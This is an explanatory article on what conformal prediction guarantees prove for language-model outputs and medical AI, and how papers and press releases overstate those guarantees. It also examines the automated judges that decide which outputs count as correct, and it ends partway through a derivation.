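# How to check claims of guaranteed reliability from conformal prediction in language models and medicine

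## What a conformal guarantee says

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for attaching an error rate to the output of a predictive model. Instead of a single answer, it returns a prediction set, which is a group of candidate answers or diagnoses for one case. The set is built to contain the correct one at a rate the user picks in advance. That rate is the target level, written 1 − α, so a target of 90% means α = 0.1. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators began developing the method in the late 1990s. It works with any model, even one whose inner workings nobody can inspect, which has made it popular now that large neural networks are common. In *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, Campos, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) counted 16 computer-science preprints containing the phrase "conformal prediction" in 2018 and 224 in 2023.

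Researchers use conformal prediction in both language models and medical AI. Language models produce fluent statements that are false, and a hospital that buys a diagnostic model needs to know how often it errs. FUTURE-AI, a consensus guideline for AI in healthcare, requires calibrated uncertainty outputs from such models, as *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* points out (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025). Papers in both fields often describe their conformal results as "rigorous" or "guaranteed". Those descriptions rest on one theorem in probability, which is correct and can be proved in a paragraph. Most of the problems arise when people make claims about patients or chatbots that go beyond what the theorem proves.

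### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Most applied work uses split conformal prediction, which splits the data, using some cases to train the model and others to set a threshold. Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2002, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024). Full conformal prediction uses every case for both purposes, but it has to retrain the model for each candidate answer, which usually takes too much computation with a large network.

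Kladny and colleagues use a model that takes an image of a small patch of stained colon tissue and assigns a probability to each of nine tissue types. For one patch, their prediction set contains the correct label, "normal colon mucosa", and an incorrect one, "cancer-associated stroma". Building such a set takes four steps.

1. Hold out n labelled cases that played no part in training. These form the calibration set.
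2. Give the correct answer of each calibration case a nonconformity score, a number that is higher the worse the answer fits the model's output. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. If the true tissue type got a probability of 0.97, the score is 0.03; if it got 0.10, the score is 0.90.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
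4. For a new case, score every candidate answer in the same way and return all those at or below the threshold.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores, because 100 × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.85, the system returns every tissue type to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. A new patch with 0.55 on normal mucosa, 0.30 on cancer-associated stroma and the rest spread over the other seven types gets a set of two labels. A patch with 0.96 on a single type gets a set of one. Larger sets show where the model is less sure.

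### Why the set contains the correct answer

The proof depends on one assumption, that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. This means that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Loosely speaking, you couldn't tell from the data which case is the new one.

The new case's correct answer also has a score, although nobody knows it yet, so together with the 99 calibration cases there are 100 scores. Under exchangeability, and assuming no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The prediction set contains the correct answer exactly when the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, which means that it ranks among the 90 smallest of the 100 scores. The probability of this is 90/100.

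The same argument covers the general case. If k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, the new score falls at or below the k-th smallest calibration score with probability k/(n+1). This probability is at least 1 − α because k is at least (n+1)(1−α), and it exceeds 1 − α by less than 1/(n+1) because rounding up adds less than one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) give the argument in this form in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. If scores can tie, the lower bound still holds, but coverage, the rate at which prediction sets contain a correct answer, may exceed the upper bound.

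The "+1" in the formula accounts for the new case. With 100 calibration scores and a 90% target, taking the 90th score would give coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%, slightly below the target. The formula picks the 91st, which gives 90.1%. When there are too few calibration cases, the position can exceed the number of scores. With eight cases and the same target, it is 8.1, which rounds up to 9, and there is no ninth score. The method then sets the threshold to infinity and returns every candidate. A pathologist would get all nine tissue types for every patch, which always includes the right one but gives no information. Such an output is called vacuous, and the theorem still holds for it.

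The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the model. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme example of a score that is random noise. With nine tissue types and a 90% target, such a score would include each type in the set about 90% of the time, so the average set would hold about eight labels and coverage would still be 90%. A report of "guaranteed 90% coverage" is therefore no evidence that the model is any good, and the size of the sets is a better indication.

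The guarantee depends on exchangeability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from one finite pool, such as the two halves of a shuffled benchmark. A new case from a different source is generally not exchangeable with the calibration cases, because its score may tend towards one end of the ranking.

Reusing data can invalidate the guarantee even when all the cases are exchangeable. If the training cases are also used for calibration, the model has already fitted them, so their scores are too low and the threshold is too strict for new cases. In a less obvious example, which Angelopoulos and colleagues set as an exercise, a researcher picks whichever of two trained models has the smaller error on the calibration set, then computes the threshold from those same cases. The guarantee no longer applies, because the choice of model favoured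 the calibration cases over the new case.

The 90% is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new case. Statisticians call this average marginal coverage. Kladny and colleagues define the probability explicitly over the new case, its label and the calibration set. Because the new case is random, the 90% need not hold for each kind of patient. Coverage could be 95% for four fifths of patients and 70% for the rest and still average 90%. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, a technical paper from 2026, also cautions that marginal coverage does not imply coverage within subgroups. Because the calibration set is random too, a system with a threshold computed once and then fixed may have long-run coverage somewhat above or below 90%.

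### Filtering the statements in a generated text

A language model writing free text could produce too many different answers for anyone to score them all, so Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, delete doubtful statements from the one answer the model has written. They call this conformal factuality; claim filtering is a plainer name.

In their implementation, GPT-4 writes an answer and then, in response to a second prompt, breaks it into short, separate claims. Each claim gets a confidence score. The scoring rule that did best in their tests samples five more answers to the same question and checks how often they support the claim. The filter drops claims whose scores don't meet a cut-off, which is the only part that needs calibrating, and GPT-4 merges the rest into prose.

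For calibration, Mohri and Hashimoto reduce each response to a single number. Someone labels every claim in a calibration response as factual or not, and the response's score is the lowest cut-off at which only factual claims remain. For example, a response might have five claims with confidence 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, of which those at 0.6 and 0.2 are false. If a claim must score above the cut-off to stay, as in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a cut-off of 0.6 removes both false claims, along with the true claim at 0.5. The response's score is therefore 0.6, the confidence of its most confident false claim. A high score is a bad sign for a response, even though high confidence is a good sign for a claim. This response score is the nonconformity score in the procedure described earlier.

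As before, the procedure sorts the n response scores, takes the one in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, and uses it as the cut-off for every future response. With 99 labelled responses and α = 0.1, the most confident falsehood in a new response passes the filter only if its score is among the ten highest of the 100. Otherwise the filter removes it and every less confident falsehood, since, as *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) notes, raising the threshold can only remove claims. So, with probability at least 90%, every retained claim carries the label "factual". Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) state the equivalent bound in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, which is that the chance of at least one retained claim being false is at most α.

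The guarantee applies to whole responses. At a 90% target, at least nine in ten responses should contain no claims labelled false. This differs from the share of claims that are true, because a response with one error among ten claims fails just as it would with ten errors.

An empty text, however, passes. The proof depends on this, because otherwise a response might have no safe cut-off. When GPT-4 wrote a short biography of the Colombian athlete Luis Guillermo Rivera, the filter left only an admission of uncertainty and a suggestion to use a search engine. In a medical example from Cherian and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave a four-sentence answer to a question about how often one needs a shingles vaccine, and reaching the 90% level meant deleting nearly all of it.

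The filter often does better than that. Mohri and Hashimoto tested it on 50 inputs from each of three datasets. The share of responses without a false claim could rise from 30% to 80% on biographies, from 78% to 93% on questions typed into Google, and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems. With a target of 80% on the biographies, most responses lost about half their claims. The text on the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy lost his date and place of birth and three award nominations, but it was still usable because it kept his work for *The Globe and Mail* and his teaching.

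To check factuality against the target, they repeatedly split each set of 50 in half, which left 25 responses to set the cut-off. For a target of 80%, the position is 26 × 0.8 = 20.8, rounded up to 21, and the rank argument gives 21/26, or 80.8%. The arithmetic is the same as for the tissue patches, but the event is different, and so is the amount of human judgement needed to decide whether it has occurred.

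### The five parts of a full statement

On its own, "90% guaranteed" could refer to any of several quantities, so a full statement of a conformal result has to name five things to specify which one.

1. The event. For the tissue patches, it is that the set contains the correct label. For filtered text, it is that every retained claim carries a factual label, with a blank text counting as a success. Neither event includes the output being useful, or a doctor acting on it correctly.

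2. The source of the correctness labels, meaning the marks that say whether an answer or claim is right. The mathematics takes these as given. Mohri and Hashimoto note that their guarantee holds for any definition of support by the evidence, whether the judge is a domain expert, a crowd worker or an automated fact checker. They labelled the claims themselves and counted "subjective" ones as factual, whereas Chen and colleagues used the model gpt-5-nano. In each case the guaranteed rate is a rate of passing that particular judge.

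3. The cases included. Mohri and Hashimoto used the first 50 inputs of each dataset. Cherian and colleagues removed some prompts unrelated to health from a medical benchmark. Such choices can be perfectly sensible, but the rate applies to the cases that remain.

4. What the probability averages over. In the plain theorem this is the draw of the calibration set together with the draw of the new case. A claim about one fixed system, or about one group of patients, needs a different theorem or further evidence.

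5. The assumptions. Calibration cases and new cases must be exchangeable, and nobody may have used the calibration cases to train or choose the model. Many papers add that the guarantee is "distribution-free", which means that nobody has to assume anything about the shape of the distribution: the scores may be skewed or lumpy, and coverage holds all the same. It does not remove the assumption that the cases used for calibration and the cases met in use share one distribution, whatever its shape.

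## Recognising wording that goes beyond the theorem

A statement that covers all five parts is too long for a title or a press release, so writers shorten it. Readers can then take the result to mean more than it does. The changes are easiest to follow in the paper *ConU*, which gives the short version and, a few pages later, the conditions that belong with it.

### What ConU tested and how its authors described it

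*ConU* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) built prediction sets for language models that answer questions in free text. The method needs only the model's text output, so it works with commercial systems that don't provide their internal probabilities. The model writes ten candidate answers to each question, and the method gives each candidate an uncertainty score based on two equally weighted measures. The first is how many of the ten share the candidate's meaning. The second is how similar the candidate is to each meaning among the ten, with common meanings counting more.

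Suppose a model is asked about a case of anaemia and names iron deficiency seven times, thalassaemia twice and lead poisoning once. If any two different diagnoses have a similarity of 0.3, the formula gives these diagnoses uncertainty scores of 0.52, 0.83 and 0.89. A threshold of 0.85 would keep the first two and drop lead poisoning. The threshold comes from calibration questions in the usual way, with the uncertainty score of the correct candidate as the nonconformity score.

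A program counts a candidate answer as correct if its similarity to the reference answer, measured with the small language model DistilRoBERTa, is at least 0.7.

Wang and colleagues tested seven language models, including GPT-3.5-turbo and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, on two general question-answering datasets (TriviaQA and CoQA) and two datasets of medical examination questions (MedQA and MedMCQA). They split each dataset at random, with one calibration question for every ten test questions, so about 270 of the 3,000 questions they used from TriviaQA were for calibration. At α = 0.1, coverage across the 28 combinations of model and dataset ranged from 90.19% (Vicuna-13B on TriviaQA) to 100% (LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on MedQA). The average set contained between 1.03 and 4.28 answers.

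Those are good results for what the experiment measured. The abstract describes them as "strict control over the correctness coverage rate", and the coverage is called "rigorous" elsewhere in the paper. The introduction goes further and says that the sets "always encompass the correct answers" at various error rates. But at 90.19% coverage, nearly one set in ten contains no correct answer.

The method section makes two assumptions. Calibration and test questions must be exchangeable, and at least one of the ten candidates for each test question must count as correct, which excludes questions where all ten are wrong. Under "Limitations", the authors add that real applications would need a way to verify that a correct answer is among the candidates, which they have not yet developed. They also note that their findings cover only four datasets and that they hope to extend the method to data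 that are not exchangeable.

A reader who finishes the paper can therefore work out roughly what it supports, but one who reads only the abstract would see "strict control" in "medical scenarios" and might not guess that the medical part consists of exam questions. Similar wording persists in *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025), which describes its average error rates as "strictly controlled".

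### Five ways in which a claim grows

**An average rate becomes a certainty.** This usually happens when a writer leaves out the rate. MIT's *Making AI models more trustworthy for high-stakes settings* (2025), a press release about a method for making prediction sets smaller, describes a set of probable diagnoses "along with a guarantee that the correct diagnosis is somewhere in the set". A picture caption in MIT's departmental copy of the release has "a strong guarantee that one of those diagnoses is correct". The release later mentions a "probability guarantee" but never gives a target level. Most people wouldn't call a 90% target a guarantee that the correct diagnosis is in the set, because one patient in ten would get a set without it.

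**A population rate becomes a rate for this patient.** *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient* (Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2023), a commentary in *Nature Medicine*, argues that models with good average accuracy can still give individual patients unreliable advice. It proposes conformal prediction as a remedy, and describes it as turning a rough notion of uncertainty into "a rigorous assessment of uncertainty for each individual". In its example, a patient with a headache gets a shortlist of possible causes instead of the single answer "migraine". The list depends on that patient's data, but the 95% attached to it is the share of patients whose lists contain the true diagnosis, so it is a population average like the accuracy figures the commentary criticises.

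The same change can happen within a paragraph. The skin lesion paper *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* correctly describes a "marginal guarantee", then in the next sentence offers an uncertainty bound "for each individual".

**A benchmark label is treated as the truth.** In ConU, "correct" means that a program found an answer similar enough to a reference. Wang and colleagues define this openly, but other people's descriptions of the work tend to omit it. In its summary of the paper, also titled *ConU*, the software company PromptLayer writes of "statistical guarantees about the accuracy of the generated answer sets", which sounds like a claim about medicine or general knowledge. Li, Yan and colleagues, in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, filter doubtful details out of descriptions of images.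 Their abstract offers statistical guarantees on the "factuality" of the output, but readers have to look beyond it to learn who or what judged the facts.

**Some writers present an assumption as a benefit.** The proof behind conformal prediction requires exchangeability. Yet in *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*, Papangelou, Kyriakidis and colleagues (2025) list the "i.i.d. assumption" (that cases are independent draws from one distribution) among the method's "favorable features". They also write that conformal prediction "can overcome domain shifts", meaning differences between the data used to build a model and the data it is later applied to.

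The next sentence in their article adds an important qualifier, that the method can keep its coverage guarantees when "coupled with larger or new representative calibration datasets". This is reasonable, because a hospital that labels a fresh sample of its own patients and recomputes the threshold has made the calibration cases resemble the new ones again. But the new labels are what correct for the shift, and someone has to collect them. The authors acknowledge that this can be difficult, especially for rare conditions.

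They also report an experiment without new labels, in which they calibrated a model that sorts lymphomas into three molecular subtypes and then applied it to 789 samples from another dataset. A statistical test indicated that the two datasets had different distributions (p = 0.017). With a 95% target, coverage on the second dataset was 96.6%, and they conclude that they "proved" the classifier's ability to generalise to different distributions. The result is encouraging, but it concerns one pair of datasets, and both used the same type of gene-expression chip and the same type of preserved tissue. A different shift could reduce coverage, and they cite work by Kasa and Taylor that found frequent violations of the coverage guarantee under shift.

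**Coverage is presented as safety.** According to Papangelou and colleagues, a set with only one label "mathematically guarantees a safe decision with high confidence". The theorem has no term for safety and gives no separate error rate for sets with one label. In their smallest experiment, they predicted whether 16 test patients would respond to the drug infliximab, with a 95% coverage target. Fourteen patients got a single label and two got both labels. The article's table gives 93.75% coverage, or 15 out of 16. A set with both labels can't miss in a yes-or-no problem, so the one error must belong to a patient with a single label. The error rate among single-label predictions was therefore one in 14, or 7.1%. One error is far too few to show that the true rate exceeds 5%, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a rate of 5% or less for this group.

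ConU has a similar gap between coverage and usefulness. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on MedQA, coverage was 100%, but the average set held more than four answers. When Wang and colleagues took the least uncertain answer from each set, accuracy on that dataset rose from 37.88% to 40.80%, so a user who wanted one answer would still get a wrong one more than half the time. Yet in discussing this dataset, ConU refers to "real-world high-stakes situations" in which "we can ensure" that the small set contains the correct answer.

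### From papers to press offices and companies

In their *Nature Medicine* commentary, Banerji and colleagues write that the shortlist is guaranteed to contain the true diagnosis "subject to some general assumptions" and at a confidence level that the clinician chooses. The University of Southampton's press release about the commentary, *Unlocking the clinical potential of AI* (2023), mentions a better understanding of uncertainty "for each patient" but omits both the assumptions and the confidence level. The release doesn't explicitly promise coverage, so it isn't false in the way that "always" is, but a clinician who reads it would have no reason to ask what the assumptions were. Later work by several of the same authors keeps the same emphasis, including *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* (Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues, 2025).

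A summary for doctors departs further from its source, a 2026 review of 106 studies. In the review, *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, Ashby, Nguyen and Luo state that the coverage result is marginal and holds under exchangeability. They add that natural language is "inherently sequential and non-exchangeable", so the assumption is "a mathematical approximation" when applied to language models. The summary, from the medical education platform Omnicuris, argues that because patient populations differ between places and demographic groups, distribution-free tools provide "crucial robustness against dataset shift". This reverses the logic, because differences between populations are a common reason for exchangeability to fail.

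Omnicuris then tells hospitals that they can deploy automated assistance "while maintaining strict safeguards for patient safety". The summary also strengthens a finding unrelated to the theorem. Ashby and colleagues report that methods that don't use a model's internal scores "tend to" outperform those that do, but the summary replaces "tend to" with "consistently".

Companies' general descriptions of the method can be just as loose. Packt's *How conformal prediction differs from traditional machine learning*, an excerpt from a textbook for practitioners, promises "mathematically guaranteed, well-calibrated predictions every time", whatever the data distribution or dataset size. With a very small dataset, the method can meet that guarantee only by returning every possible answer. BBVA AI Factory's *Conformal Prediction*, from a bank's data science unit, describes a classifier where "the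 prediction's certainty is guaranteed". Ardigen's *Conformal Prediction in Classification* says the method "quantifies the uncertainty of each prediction separately".

These are explainers, however, not offers to sell a diagnostic tool. Few clinical product pages appear to promise a conformal guarantee. The evidence of overstatement therefore comes from papers, press releases and educational summaries, and it would be unfair to extend it to medical device makers as a group.

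One of the closest things to a product page is a description by AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, of a finance system that uses prediction sets to decide which of a language model's classifications a person should check. Its wording is more careful than that of most of the papers. AWS explains that "guarantee" here means a mathematical property, "not a product warranty or service commitment". It also states that coverage is an average over all inputs and may be lower for some groups, and that the guarantee no longer holds when the input data drift.

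Even so, the description of the results goes a little too far. AWS tested the system on 652 multiple-choice questions in subjects such as marketing and econometrics. It set aside the 40 questions on which the model was least confident, calibrated on half of the rest, and then mixed the 40 hard ones into the last of three test batches. Coverage in that batch was 92.2%, and AWS concludes that "the conformal guarantee is maintained". But the hard questions could not have been in the calibration set, so the batch was not exchangeable with it and the guarantee didn't apply. Coverage stayed above 90% anyway, which is useful to know, but this is an observed result and not one the theorem guaranteed. AWS also writes that the same architecture "applies directly" to credit ratings and money-laundering alerts, neither of which it tested.

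A description can be short without being misleading. In about two sentences, *Conformal Prediction*, a glossary entry from the image-recognition software company Ultralytics, gives an example rate of 95% and adds "provided the calibration data and new data are exchangeable".

### Hullman's four misconceptions

In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024), the computer scientist Jessica Hullman collects similar errors from papers on medical uses of the method and sorts them into four misconceptions. Three involve claiming too much, and the fourth applies to critics.

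1. Conformal prediction provides individualised uncertainty. Hullman's example is the *Nature Medicine* commentary. She agrees with its aim, but objects to its description of conformal prediction as a tool for "personalized measures of uncertainty". Without further assumptions, nobody can guarantee a useful coverage rate for each particular patient, although weaker versions are possible. In a reply to a reader, she suggests where the confusion comes from: people see that the method uses information about the individual to build the set, and infer that the coverage rate is individual as well. The commentary's phrase "some general assumptions" doesn't solve this, because exchangeability alone gives only the average.

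2. The nonconformity score makes the method robust to distribution shift. Some authors describe the score as a measure of how strange a new case is, as if it could raise an alarm when an unfamiliar kind of patient arrives. Papangelou and colleagues write that it "indicates how strange an instance is compared with other instances". But the usual score only compares a label with the model's own output. If a model has never seen a certain type of brain haemorrhage and gives "migraine" a probability of 0.99, then migraine gets a score of 0.01. The shortlist will probably contain migraine and nothing else, and no alarm goes off.

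3. Robustness to shift is available without any extra knowledge. Researchers have developed versions of conformal prediction that keep some form of coverage when the data change, and authors sometimes cite these as though they came free. One version gives more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new population, which requires an estimate of how much more common each kind of case has become. Another, by Gibbs and colleagues, makes fewer assumptions than any other that Hullman knows of, but users still have to specify the class of shifts they want protection against. If the actual shift is outside that class, they are back to hoping that coverage holds.

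4. Conformal prediction can only provide marginal coverage. Hullman finds this in sceptical papers, which show that the simplest method fails for some subgroups or under some shift and then dismiss the whole approach. As she points out, this overlooks methods with coverage guarantees for each class or for chosen groups. Ashby and colleagues describe one that calibrates each class separately. With 900 calibration images spread evenly over nine tissue types, it would compute nine thresholds from 100 images each, and the 90% would then hold within every tissue type. The cost is that each threshold rests on fewer cases, and a type with only eight images would be in every set.

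Papangelou and colleagues make this error too, in an otherwise good paragraph on the method's limits. They write that conformal prediction cannot provide guarantees for "structured subgroups of the data", but earlier in the article they describe the version that does. An article can evidently claim too much in one place and too little in another, so a reader has to check each claim separately.

### The case for the usual wording

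Many statisticians would reasonably say that "guarantee" is a term of art that specialists know how to read. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) describes conformal predictors as providing "set predictions with guaranteed confidence level", which is standard usage in the field. To a statistician, "guaranteed" means that a theorem bounds the error rate under stated conditions, much as "significant" in a trial report means something narrower than "important". The word also distinguishes conformal prediction from methods with no such theorem. "Rigorous" is defensible on the same grounds when it describes how the threshold was derived.

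Good technical writing often states which quantity is guaranteed. *Statistical methods for assessing the factual accuracy of large language models* (Candes, 2024), the abstract of a talk on claim filtering, uses the phrase "a finite-sample guarantee on the error rate". The guaranteed quantity is the error rate, and to a statistician "finite-sample" means that the result doesn't depend on having an enormous calibration set.

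Most of these papers do state their conditions. Wang and colleagues numbered their assumptions, Papangelou and colleagues spent a paragraph on what marginal coverage leaves out, and even the commentary for doctors mentions assumptions in half a sentence. An abstract has a word limit, and nobody expects it to contain a whole proof. A failed assumption also removes only the guarantee, and coverage can still hold up without it. One reader of Hullman's post, who works with health insurance claims, expected the Covid pandemic to ruin the coverage of his predictions and reported that it didn't, though he gave no figures, so this is weak evidence.

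The strength of this defence depends on who is reading, and there is little direct evidence on that. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), which Hullman co-wrote, notes that people who describe the guarantee as applying to one specific set overlook what the rate averages over. The misreadings in Hullman's blog post come from published papers, written by people who had studied the method at least enough to apply it. A busy doctor with only a press release seems unlikely to do better, although this is an inference and not a result from testing doctors.

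Another commenter on Hullman's post took an ambiguous set to mean that the model couldn't classify that case at the desired level of accuracy, without claiming to know the probability for the individual. Hullman thought this reading was fine.

Even readers who understand "guarantee" correctly may be misled. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for images of cervical cells with the sets of labels that several experts gave the same images. The prediction sets reliably contained the true class, but they often included unlikely classes too. A doctor who understood the coverage rate might still assume that every class in the set was a serious possibility. The speaker in Wharton's *Statistical Methods for Assessing the Factual Accuracy of Large Language Models*, who develops methods of this kind, also writes that the guarantees of methods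 that make few assumptions are often "misaligned with practitioners' needs".

Defending "guaranteed coverage" as a technical term works best when the phrase appears in a paper for specialists that states the conditions nearby. The defence is much weaker for a press release or a course for doctors, where readers have no reason to know the technical meaning and may never see the paper. It doesn't help with "always", "safe" or "for each individual", because these words have no special meaning in conformal prediction that would make the sentences true.

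## Checking who decided what counts as correct

In ConU, a program counted an answer as correct if it was similar enough to a reference answer. Every conformal method needs such a rule, because a calibration case has no nonconformity score until a person or a program has marked an answer as correct. The proof takes these marks as given, so when a program assigns them, a 90% guarantee means the program would accept 90% of the outputs on average. A doctor might accept more or fewer of the same outputs.

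### The acceptance rules in Conformal Language Modeling

In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) build prediction sets out of free text. Their method draws responses from a language model one at a time, leaves out those that look poor or repeat earlier ones, and stops once the set seems good enough or after 20 draws. It guarantees that, at a chosen rate, the set contains at least one acceptable response. A second filter picks out individual sentences that are likely to be correct.

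What counts as acceptable differs by task. Two use ROUGE-L, which scores the word overlap between two texts from 0 to 1, based on the longest sequence of words they share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

| Task | A whole response is acceptable if | A single sentence is acceptable if |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | it exactly matches a reference answer, ignoring articles, capitals and punctuation | (no sentence-level test) |
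| News summaries | its ROUGE-L score against the human summaries is at least 0.35 | its ROUGE-L score against part of a human summary is at least 0.4 |
| Chest X-ray reports | a classifier gives it the same 14 labels as the radiologist's report | its ROUGE-L score against a sentence of that report is at least 0.4 |

The classifier in the X-ray task is CheXbert, a language model that reads the text of a report and labels each of 14 conditions as blank, positive, negative or uncertain. Quach and colleagues ran it on each generated report and on the radiologist's report for the same X-ray. If all 14 labels matched, they counted the generated report as acceptable. This procedure does not compare the generated report with the image.

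Requiring a generated report to match the radiologist's on all 14 labels is strict in some cases and lenient in others. A generated report that doesn't mention a condition fails if the radiologist wrote that the condition was absent, even though neither report describes any disease. But the labels don't record side or severity, so "small effusion on the left" could match "large effusion on the right". If the radiologist missed something, a generated report is likely to fail if it mentions it and can pass if it misses it too.

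The rule for sentences is looser. The paper's abstract describes the selected sentences as "independently correct", with guarantees, but in the experiments a sentence counted as correct if its word overlap with the radiologist's wording was at least 0.4. Suppose the radiologist wrote "There is no pulmonary interstitial edema" and the model wrote "There is mild pulmonary interstitial edema". Five of the six words match in order, so the false sentence scores 0.83 and passes. "The heart is mildly enlarged" means the same as "Mild cardiomegaly", but it scores 0 and fails because the two share no words.

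Quach and colleagues explicitly assume that the acceptance rule is "a good proxy" for quality. They write that the most reliable rule would be to ask real users, or to take a majority vote among annotators with clear guidelines. They chose the overlap cut-offs by checking examples by hand.

### How each kind of judge errs

Exact matching rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. If the only reference answer is "Sinclair Lewis", it marks "the novelist Sinclair Lewis" wrong.

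Word overlap can accept false answers and reject correct ones, as the X-ray sentences show, and the cut-off affects which error is more common. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE at a cut-off of 0.3 with human labels on 200 answers and found that ROUGE counted many false answers as correct. A language model used as a judge agreed better with the human labels. The sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the language model disagreed, so it is better evidence of the direction of the errors than of how often they usually occur.

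Sentence similarity, the kind of measure used in ConU, handles paraphrase better. But it can still rate two sentences as close when a single word changes the meaning, as in "increase the dose" and "reduce the dose". Neither sentence similarity nor ROUGE-L has a standard cut-off. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, list earlier papers that required a ROUGE-L score above 0.3, a ROUGE-L score above 0.5 or a cosine similarity above 0.9.

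**Report classifiers.** In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026), radiologists compared 970 generated reports with the X-rays, ten for each of 97 examinations. They judged a report acceptable if it was right about everything clinically relevant. The correlation between CheXbert's score and their verdict was −0.07 across reports. Averaged by examination, it was −0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so a higher CheXbert score did not indicate a better report. GREEN, a measure designed to count clinically significant errors, did much better, with a correlation of 0.70.

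The radiologists also rejected 30 of the 97 original reports, which the automated measures use as the correct answers. CheXbert counts every mismatch equally, so omitting a collapsed lung counts the same as inventing a minor change in a bone. The 97 examinations were those the radiologists finished in the time available, and one model wrote all the generated reports, so the exact correlations may not hold elsewhere. But *RadEval* (2025) found the same problem by counting errors. Reports with higher CheXbert scores tended to contain more errors that radiologists considered significant.

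**Language models.** A language model can recognise a paraphrase and detect a negation, but its judgement depends on the question in its prompt. Valjakka and colleagues distinguish between asking whether the reference supports everything in an answer and asking whether anything in the answer is false. Suppose the question is who wrote *Babbitt* and the reference is "Sinclair Lewis". The answer "Sinclair Lewis, who won the Nobel Prize in 1930" is true, but the reference doesn't support the part about the prize, so the answer passes only if the prompt asks whether anything is false.

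One person labelled 900 answers for factual correctness, and a second labelled 300 of them. Their agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The automated judges' labels agreed with the first person's substantially less. Judges asked whether an answer was supported tended to reject correct answers. For most pairings of judge and answering model, asking whether the answer was false brought the labels closer to the human ones. Readers therefore need the judge's prompt as well as its name to know what a guarantee covers.

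Ratings on a scale have similar problems. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) used conformal prediction to find which human ratings of a summary were compatible with a model judge's rating. For factual consistency, rated from 1 to 5, the sets at a 90% target held on average between 4.5 and 5 of the five possible ratings, so the model's rating ruled out almost nothing. This is partly because the scoring method was simple. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the judge's internal probabilities and got intervals only about 1.2 points wide for the same criterion, with summaries from the same benchmark and GPT-4o mini as judge in both studies. But when they applied the same method to solutions to school mathematics problems, the intervals were 3.5 points wide, out of a possible 4.

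### Two labelling procedures up close

In Cherian and colleagues' medical experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers and GPT-4o split them into claims. GPT-3.5-Turbo then decided whether a reference answer substantiated each claim. People wrote some of the reference answers and language models wrote others. In K-QA, one part of the data, physicians wrote gold-standard answers to 201 of the 1,077 questions, and a language model answered the rest. Cherian and colleagues call these references "pseudo-ground-truth".

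Cherian and colleagues used Mohri and Hashimoto's filter to cut the answer about the shingles vaccine to the 90% level. GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled the claims by comparing them with a reference, so 90% is the rate at which it would label every remaining claim in an answer as substantiated. A true claim that the reference doesn't mention counts against the answer. A false claim may pass if the reference contains the same error, or if the model repeats an error it made when writing the answer. The researchers also needed labels for 8,516 biographies. To avoid the cost of human labelling, they again used a language model, this time with passages from Wikipedia.

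Chen and colleagues checked their judge, gpt-5-nano, against two graduate students who independently labelled 200 randomly chosen claims from biographies. The model agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model performs about as well as an individual human annotator.

That is a reasonable conclusion about these claims, and many papers offer less. But the students disagreed on 54 claims, and one of them must have been wrong each time, so their average error rate was at least 13.5%. Matching them doesn't show that a judge is accurate enough to support a statement about 90% factuality. The agreement rates also don't show whether the model tends to accept false claims or reject true ones, though its prompt includes an instruction to answer "false" when a case is ambiguous,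 which should push it towards rejecting.

The check also covered only biographies, although the paper's experiments included mathematics and questions typed into a search engine. For the mathematics problems, gpt-5-nano also wrote the reference material.

### From "accepted" to "correct"

A short identity connects the guaranteed rate with the one that readers care about. Every output is either accepted or rejected by the judge, and either right or wrong in fact. The right outputs are the accepted ones, minus those that are accepted but wrong, plus those that are rejected but right:

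P(correct) = P(accepted) − P(accepted but wrong) + P(rejected but right)

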